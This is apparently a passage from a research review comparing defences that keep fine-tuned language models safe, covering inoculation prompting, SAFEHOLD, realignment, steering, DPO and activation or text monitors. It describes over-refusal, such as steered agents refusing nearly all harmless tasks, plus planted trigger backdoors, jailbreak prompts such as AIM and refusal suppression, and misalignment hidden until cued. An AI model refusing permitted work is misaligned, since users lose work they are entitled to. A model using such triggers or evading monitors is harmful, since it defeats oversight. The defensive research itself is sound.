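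Selected examples gave the best overall balance, as Kaczér and colleagues conclude. Preventative steering was slightly better at preventing misalignment, but reinforcement learning with it left the model well below its original accuracy of 66%. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The selected examples contained no refusals, so the results do not show that they would preserve refusals.

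Mixing in harmless data can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 22% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data.

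In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

Dubiński and colleagues note that mixing in the harmless data also reduces misbehaviour when these cues are present. A provider should still test a fine-tuned model with prompts that resemble its training data. If harmful compliance can depend on context in the same way, a standard set such as AdvBench could miss it.

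### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) deliberately used this dependence on context in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a system prompt to the training data instructing the model to show the unwanted trait, then removed the prompt after training. In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. For emergent misalignment, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after three kinds of training, while the model still learned the narrow task.

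The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait more likely, so training has less to change. If a Spanish word has a probability p of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the gradient for that word's score, 1 − p, falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The capitals remain unlikely, so the model still learns them. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that irrelevant prompts, and prompts that mentioned code but not its errors, did not work.

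Inoculation prompting needs no extra data and adds almost no computation to training, but its results vary. In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, it removed less than half of the misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model but was effective in a 32-billion-parameter model. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, the prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because an aligned model refuses to show it. This could be a particular problem for protecting refusals, because the natural inoculation prompt would tell the model to comply with harmful requests, and a well-aligned model would reject that instruction.

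The unwanted behaviour can also return after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, as did harmless prompts with a similar form and some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning, but did not disappear.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that trigger prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. A provider might therefore use activations to choose which prompts to test, even if no single activation direction marks the behaviour.

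### Limiting changes to the model's answers

A provider that controls the training objective can penalise unwanted changes directly. The KL penalty in the table above compares the probabilities that the current and original models give each possible next token:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the current probability of token v, and q(v) is the original one. The penalty is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If the original model opens its answer with a refusing word 90% of the time and a complying word 10% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses these figures, the penalty is 1.76.

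Kaczér and colleagues applied this penalty to the customer's own training data, where it resists the changes the customer wants. With the penalty, the model could not learn the swapped arithmetic at all, because the correct answers were too unlikely under the original model. The penalty may interfere less with realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

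Keeping the overall change to the model small is therefore a crude defence. The penalty on activations did not reduce emergent misalignment, and Guo and colleagues found that even a short training run made refusals more sensitive to small weight changes.

In 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed a more targeted limit, a fine-tuning objective that restricts changes most strongly at the first few tokens of an answer. They argued that safety training mainly affects those tokens, so a model that begins by complying will usually continue. The restriction should do little harm to performance on tasks where the important content comes later, but more on tasks such as classification, where the first token may be the whole answer.

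Protecting the opening of a response is not enough if the model learns to refuse first and then give harmful content. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen coding model on harmful examples. For 32 requests, the model still had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of these cases it refused and then gave harmful content.

### SAFEHOLD

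Tian and colleagues designed SAFEHOLD to protect the whole refusal. Before training, the provider selects eight harmful prompts from AdvBench and records the aligned model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. At every training step, SAFEHOLD then minimises

loss = task loss + 0.6 × anchoring loss + refusal loss

The anchoring loss is D(p‖q) at the first answer token, averaged over the eight prompts. It keeps the probabilities of all possible first tokens close to the aligned model's. The refusal loss is the average of −log(probability) over every token of a fixed two-sentence refusal, which trains the model to finish a refusal as well as start one. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, neither term directly limits what the model can learn from the customer's examples.

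The team trained five models on 300 harmful examples for two epochs, then tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. They also measured how often the models fully refused XSTest's safe prompts and how well they did on HumanEval, a programming test. The table gives averages over the five models. LiSA alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples. SafeMERGE repairs the model after training by merging some of its layers with aligned ones. Buffer-and-Reinforce absorbs harmful updates during training and adds a separately trained refusal module at the end.

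| Method | Harmful requests answered | Safe prompts refused | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52% | 4% | 42% |
| No defence | 95% | 59% | 38% |
| Vaccine | 94% | 18% | 35% |
| LiSA | 47% | 11% | 35% |
| SafeMERGE | 83% | 17% | 35% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| SAFEHOLD | 23% | 3% | 48% |

SAFEHOLD had the best average on every measure, and the trained models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals. Safety Anchor had held harmful scores to about 6% in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but here it left harmful compliance at 73%. It apparently works much less well with entirely harmful data and requests for code.

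An ablation supports protecting the full refusal rather than only its first token. With anchoring alone, the models answered 72% of harmful requests. This fell to 62% when the refusal loss was added for only the first token, and to 23% when it was added for the whole refusal. With the refusal loss but no anchoring, the models answered 43%.

Some of the results are hard to explain, though. Training on harmful requests with compliant answers would normally make a model refuse less, yet the undefended models refused 59% of XSTest's safe prompts while answering 95% of harmful requests. SAFEHOLD's results also depend heavily on the weight of the refusal loss. At half the default weight, the models answered 49% of harmful requests and refused 13% of safe prompts. At double the default weight, they answered 38% and refused 16%. Oddly, over-refusal was much lower at the default than at either of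 these weights. The researchers compared the weights on the same tests they used for their main results, so the default's better performance may be partly luck.

The trial also provides little evidence about ordinary customers. All the training data was harmful, so the models had no legitimate new skill to learn, and HumanEval measured only whether they could still program. SAFEHOLD could plausibly prevent accidental loss of safety too, since its safety terms do not depend on the customer's data. But like GuardSpace and Safety Anchor, it might interfere with legitimate training on requests that resemble harmful ones, which the trial did not test.

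### Adding a safety prompt at deployment

A provider can also leave the training unchanged and alter the prompt afterwards. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt, then adding one at deployment that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. If the safety prompt were also used in training, the model could learn to answer helpfully in spite of it. Leaving it out makes deployment differ from training, so what the model learned in fine-tuning may carry over less strongly.

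This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, where the special prompt appears only during training. Both methods rely on a model behaving differently in different contexts, and experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show how large those differences can be. They also suggest that behaviour learned in training could return despite a safety prompt if a user's request closely resembles the training data.

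Lyu and colleagues tested the method on harmless training data, including mathematics and medical questions, so their results concern accidental loss of safety. The method requires no extra training, though a strongly worded safety prompt could increase over-refusal. It offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can leave the prompt out.

BackdoorAlign, a related method, trains the model to associate a secret string with refusing, and the provider adds the string to every request. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested it against an attack that edits a model's weights to make it misclassify texts containing a trigger word. Including the string changed the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points, so any protection came mostly from the extra safety training. The result is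 weak evidence about refusals, but it shows the value of testing such a defence with and without its secret string.

### Realignment after training

If a fine-tuned model fails a safety test, the provider can train it further on refusals. This can work quickly when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Guo and colleagues, for example, restored refusals with 10 to 50 safety examples. Deliberately planted behaviour is harder to remove. Li, Liu and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that began with a Shakespearean quotation, then trained them on 50 refusals.

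| Model | Compliance with the quotation, before realignment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, chat version | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen-4B, base version | 64% | 72% |
| Llama-3B, chat version | 82% | 88% |
| Llama-1B, base version | 84% | 86% |

Realignment worked in only one of the five models. In the base version of Llama-3B, compliance rose to 100% with or without the quotation. This is a strange result of training on refusals, and it may be partly due to the scoring method, which searched for refusing words. Realignment also failed in the other three models, where compliance rose by 2 to 8 points, but those increases are only a few answers out of 50, too few to show that it made the models worse.

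More safety data may not solve the problem. After training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the earlier coding tasks. A provider who knows what the harmful data looked like can test for this, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger usually can't.

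*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several training methods for realigning models and found that DPO usually restored the most safety but reduced utility. Some other methods, including LoRA, made models with strong safeguards less safe. A provider should therefore check that a model needs repair before realigning it, and test safety and utility afterwards.

### Merging and editing weights

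Merging repairs a model by combining its weights with those of a safer one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which this reversed the safety loss from fine-tuning. In the simplest version, the provider averages the aligned weights W₁ and the fine-tuned weights W₁ + T:

αW₁ + (1 − α)(W₁ + T) = W₁ + (1 − α)T

Merging with the original model therefore shrinks the fine-tuning update, T. At α = 0.5, half of T remains, including half of whatever taught the model its new task. This can still be worthwhile if safety recovers faster than the new skill declines. SafeMERGE merges only selected layers to improve this trade-off.

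Tian and colleagues found that SafeMERGE did little against training on entirely harmful data, leaving harmful compliance at 83%. A provider would do better to discard such an update, since it contains nothing worth keeping. Merging makes more sense when training has weakened safety by accident and most of the update is useful, but a test on harmful data alone cannot show how well it works in that case.

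Antidote edits the model more selectively. It zeroes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, without retraining. Like merging, it can run after any kind of fine-tuning, because it does not depend on how the damage occurred. However, some of these weights may also serve legitimate tasks, so deleting them could make the model less useful.

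## Side-by-side comparisons of training, steering and monitoring

A developer who wants a model to give fewer harmful answers can train it further, steer it or monitor it. Papers on these approaches mostly use different models, attacks and scoring methods, so their headline figures are a poor basis for choosing an approach. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested all three under the same conditions in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. Further training with DPO protected models much better than steering did. Fine-tuning on harmless data then undid much of that protection, but a monitor caught most of the resulting harmful answers.

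### DPO against three steering methods

The comparison covered Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Every method used the same training data, 5,406 requests that each had a safe answer and an unsafe one. DPO trained the models to prefer the safe answers. The steering methods did not change the weights and instead used differences between the activations for safe and unsafe answers.

Two of the steering methods add a fixed vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the difference in means, and probe-based steering uses the weights of a linear probe trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Flow-based steering instead trains a small neural network, v, to compute the shift from the activation itself. It moves the activation in N steps:

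hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, tₖ)

Here T sets the overall strength, and tₖ = kT/N is the distance already covered. The network recomputes the shift after every step, so the path can bend, and different activations can move in different directions. If v always returned the same vector r, the steps would add up to Tr, which is ordinary activation steering.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed this form of steering to make models work a described concept into their answers. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 1.015 out of 2, compared with 0.762 for prompting. Taking one step instead of three lowered the score to 0.837. On Gemma-2-9B its lead over prompting was smaller, at 1.113 to 1.091. Guan and colleagues adapted the method to move activations for unsafe answers towards those for safe ones.

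The comparison tested each model on 313 harmful requests under two fixed attacks. AIM is a prompt to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression is an instruction to avoid the usual refusal phrases. The models were then fine-tuned on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples and tested again, with no further DPO and without recomputing the steering. The table gives averages over the three models, before and after fine-tuning.

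| Method | Attack success, AIM | Attack success, refusal suppression | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

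DPO gave the best protection against both attacks, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised AIM's success rate against the DPO models by 41 points, the largest increase for any method, but it also raised the rate against untreated models by 32 points. DPO's advantage over the untreated models shrank only from 38 points to 30, so it kept most of its benefit. The developer would still end up with an unsafe model, because fine-tuning weakened the underlying safety training.

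The models behind these averages differed widely. After fine-tuning, AIM succeeded against the DPO versions on 2.9% of requests in Llama, 41.0% in the smaller Qwen model and 86.9% in the larger one. Testing only plain requests would have revealed almost none of this vulnerability, because the DPO models' average compliance with them rose only from 0.4% to 3.6%.

Flow-based steering had the highest average over-refusal, mostly because of the smallest model, which refused 48% of XSTest's safe prompts without steering and 63% with it. The 14B model refused 3% without steering and 6% with it. The network's training may explain part of the increase. It learned only from safe and unsafe answers to requests in a safety dataset, and its training objective had no term to keep it from changing the activations of ordinary requests.

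The smallest model also lost the most usefulness under flow-based steering, with MMLU accuracy falling from 58% to 43%, while the two larger models lost nothing. Guan and colleagues report that fine-tuning barely changed the steered models' scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming. However, the smallest steered model's scores on all three tests are identical before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut the unsteered version's mathematics accuracy from 61.5% to 41.0%, so a copying or testing error seems more likely than three exact ties.

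### Why the simple vectors had so little effect

CAA and probe-based steering left the models almost unchanged, whereas the constant refusal vectors that Sheng and colleagues tested made models refuse nearly every attack. One possible reason is a difference in steering strength. Guan and colleagues used unit-length vectors with α = 1, while Joad and colleagues needed higher strengths in both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

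Steering strength is only part of the explanation, though. In a follow-up with strengths of up to 4, most settings still had little effect, and one CAA vector made Llama less safe. At α = 4, attack success rose from 39% to 62%, while over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2%. This vector evidently pushed the model towards compliance. It came from contrasting safe answers with unsafe ones, and a safe answer is not always a refusal. Arditi and colleagues instead contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, which gave a direction that reliably caused refusals. The poor CAA results are therefore stronger evidence against computing a vector from safe and unsafe answers than against constant steering in general.

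The effectiveness of flow-based steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama before fine-tuning, AIM succeeded on 7.7% of requests with steering at layer 8 and 15.3% with steering at layer 16. After fine-tuning, it succeeded on 71.2% with steering at layer 8 and 9.9% with steering at layer 16. A developer who chose the layer by testing only the original model would have picked the wrong one. These results come from single training runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

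### Quantity and quality of training data

Guan and colleagues also varied the training data for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The full dataset has 63,094 pairs of answers, many without a clear contrast between safe and unsafe. The main experiment used only the 5,406 pairs in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate under refusal suppression, which was 34.9% in the untreated model.

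| Training pairs | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 filtered | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 filtered | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 filtered | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 5,406 filtered | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| 5,000 unfiltered | 25.0% | 35.3% |
| 63,094 unfiltered | 9.9% | 35.3% |

DPO improved with more data, and filtering helped even more. DPO did better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with the full dataset, which is nearly 12 times as large. Flow-based steering gained little from using more than 200 filtered pairs and nothing from using the full dataset. CAA and probe-based steering stayed at 34% to 35% regardless of the data.

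With 200 pairs, flow-based steering beat DPO, which Guan and colleagues take as a sign that flow-based steering suits developers with little safety data. But DPO updated the weights only about twice, because it processed pairs in batches of 256 and made two passes over the data. Flow-based steering made ten passes with batches of four to eight. DPO might have done as well with smaller batches and more passes, so the experiment is weak evidence that steering needs less data.

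### Probes against text monitors

A text monitor is a separate model that reads the conversation instead of the activations. Guan and colleagues compared text monitors with activation monitors on answers that Qwen2.5-32B gave to harmful requests under the same two attacks. The monitors had to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, which is a different task from judging the request alone.

The probes and one text monitor, a 7B Qwen model, were trained on 20,000 labelled answers. The other text monitor, Qwen3Guard, is a 4B model built to detect unsafe content and was used unchanged. The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens. The rolling probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and uses the highest average, much like the probe selected for Gemini. In the last two columns, the first figure is the share of harmful answers caught and the second is the share of safe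 answers flagged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Complete answers | During generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6%, 19.0% | 90.8%, 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2%, 12.2% | 91.3%, 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 98.3%, 6.2% | 57.5%, 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8%, 5.6% | 94.8%, 5.8% |

The best probe's AUROC was only 0.014 below Qwen3Guard's, but it flagged more than three times as many safe answers at a threshold meant to flag 5%. The thresholds for complete answers were set on 51 safe examples, so each example counts for about two percentage points. With so few examples, the rate can easily miss its target by a few points, but chance alone probably would not raise it from 5% to 19%.

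The rolling probe did much better while answers were being generated, flagging fewer safe answers than any other monitor. Its first alarm typically came 14% of the way through an answer, compared with 3% for Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues did not check whether these alarms came before the harmful content. The test also contained no answers to harmless questions about dangerous subjects, so it may underestimate the false positive rates in a service that receives many such questions.

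Probes need far less computation. For an average exchange, the rolling probe needs about 4.5 million arithmetic operations and Qwen3Guard about 3.4 trillion, roughly 750,000 times as many. The 32B model itself needs about 28 trillion, counted the same way, so Qwen3Guard would add about 12% to the computation needed to run the model. Avoiding that increase is a substantial saving for a large service, but much smaller than the 750,000-fold difference between the monitors.

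Probes sometimes match or beat text monitors on accuracy. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which probes outperformed both larger language models and smaller guard models on one standard dataset. Guan's team modelled its four probes on those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized text monitors.

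*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports the largest gap in favour of a probe. Its probe on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model. The probe is more elaborate than a linear one because it keeps a running memory of the conversation. Its large training set was also labelled under the policy used in the test, which may explain much of its lead. Running the probe required one additional GPU and reduced the number of tokens the service could generate by only 0.6%.

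A developer can combine different kinds of monitors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Blocking the answers that a probe flags

Detection reduces harm only if the system acts on an alarm. Guan and colleagues tested replacing each flagged answer with a fixed refusal and, separately, asking the model to rewrite it safely. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, with attack success averaged over the two attacks.

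| Qwen2.5-14B with DPO | Attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Before fine-tuning, with blocking | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| After fine-tuning, with blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| After fine-tuning, with rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Blocking reduced attack success to below its level before fine-tuning and caused only four extra refusals among 250 safe prompts. It worked nearly as well on the fine-tuned model with flow-based steering, reducing attack success from 63.9% to 5.6%. Responding to an alarm with stronger steering was less reliable and sometimes made attacks more successful. Rewriting also gave less consistent results across models than blocking.

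Guan and colleagues stored the 14B model's completed answers, ran them through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the rolling probe to the larger model's activations. A company copying this set-up would have to run a second model more than twice the size of the first, so the probe would lose its advantage of needing little extra computation. The experiment also doesn't show whether a probe attached to the fine-tuned model would keep working. Cao and colleagues found that harmfulness remained readable at the request's last token after harmless fine-tuning, which gives some reason for optimism, but their probes read requests instead of answers.

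Text monitors can trigger blocking as well as the rolling probe can. In a DPO version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AIM attack succeeded on 18.5% of requests without a monitor and on 2.2% with either the probe or Qwen3Guard. The success rate of the refusal suppression attack fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking the finished answer, with either kind of monitor. Both attacks used fixed prompts, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to write requests whose answers it would miss.

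### Steering and its alternatives in agents

Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so a failure to refuse can result in an illegal purchase or a deleted file. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of web browsing and programming. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and its refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%.

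A drop in refusals cannot explain all of the added harm. In the other two web agents, refusals of harmful tasks rose slightly, yet completed harmful tasks increased by 27 and 43 points. These models had been poor at using websites before training, so much of the increase probably came from their getting better at it.

The team then tried to restore refusals by adding a linear probe's weights to the activations at five layers. The table shows the effect on the web agents.

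| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 96% | 0% → 98% | 73% → 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 4% → 94% | 0% → 55% | 69% → 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% → 45% | 0% → 0% | 76% → 63% |

Steering made the Llama agent useless. At a slightly lower strength, the agent refused no harmless tasks but also refused only 16% of harmful ones. One would expect this from a constant vector that moves both kinds of task across the same threshold. The steered Qwen agent kept most of its usefulness but refused fewer than half of the harmful tasks.

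The team's own method, PING, starts each of the agent's responses with a sentence about helping with safe tasks and refusing harmful ones. Another language model proposes sentences, and the software keeps the one that best combines refusing harmful tasks with performing harmless ones. In the web agents, PING raised the refusal rate for harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points and lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by about 2 points.

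PING was clearly more practical than this form of steering, but the comparison was uneven. Hahm and colleagues searched 100 sentences for one that balanced both goals but reported no similar search for a steering vector. They also measured usefulness on different tasks for the two methods. A crude version of PING, which started every response with "I can't", had much the same problem as steering. It made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks but cut its success on harmless ones from 22% to 10%.

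In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) compared steering with retraining after deliberately harmful training. They trained Gemma3-4B to give racist answers about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures. A judge model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.4 before the harmful training to 70.71 after it.

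Subtracting the average difference between the harmful model's activations and the original model's undid some of the damage, lowering the score to 50.36 at the best setting. The same strength applied five layers later left it at 69.09, possibly because the answers became less coherent. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject worked better, lowering the score to 40.79, still far above the original 1.4.

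These scores describe the model near its worst, because Gulati and Raval kept only the most misaligned of three answers to each question. Averaging all three would have given the harmful model a score of 55 instead of 71. The judge was also instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt. These choices affect every version of the model, so they are unlikely to explain why retraining did better than steering. The comparison leaves out any loss of usefulness and covers only one small model.

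### What matching settles, and for which models

Using the same data, attacks and scoring for each method rules out many of the usual explanations for a difference in results. Attack success was 2.7% with DPO and 40.7% with CAA, a gap too large to attribute to a lenient judge or an easier test. But one method can still have better settings than another, as the batch sizes and steering strengths show. The ranking therefore applies only to the versions of DPO and steering that were tested, and a better-designed steering vector could change it.

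The ranking could also change in frontier models. Guan and colleagues steered models of up to 14 billion parameters and monitored one of 32 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, have had far more safety training than a few thousand pairs can provide, and often reason at length before answering. Within the small range of sizes tested, over-refusal and lost knowledge were worst in the smallest model, while DPO's protection against AIM failed most badly in the largest.

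Evidence from larger systems is uneven. Probes have worked well on Gemini 2.5 Flash and on Beam, so they probably remain useful at scale, although Kramár and colleagues say their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Fine-tuning also weakened safety in two commercial models that Hahm and colleagues trained as programming agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 78% of harmful tasks after fine-tuning, up from 50%, and GPT-4o-mini completed 42%, up from 30%. Both models are now old, and neither test involved steering. None of these studies compares DPO with steering on a frontier model, which would require access to the model's weights.
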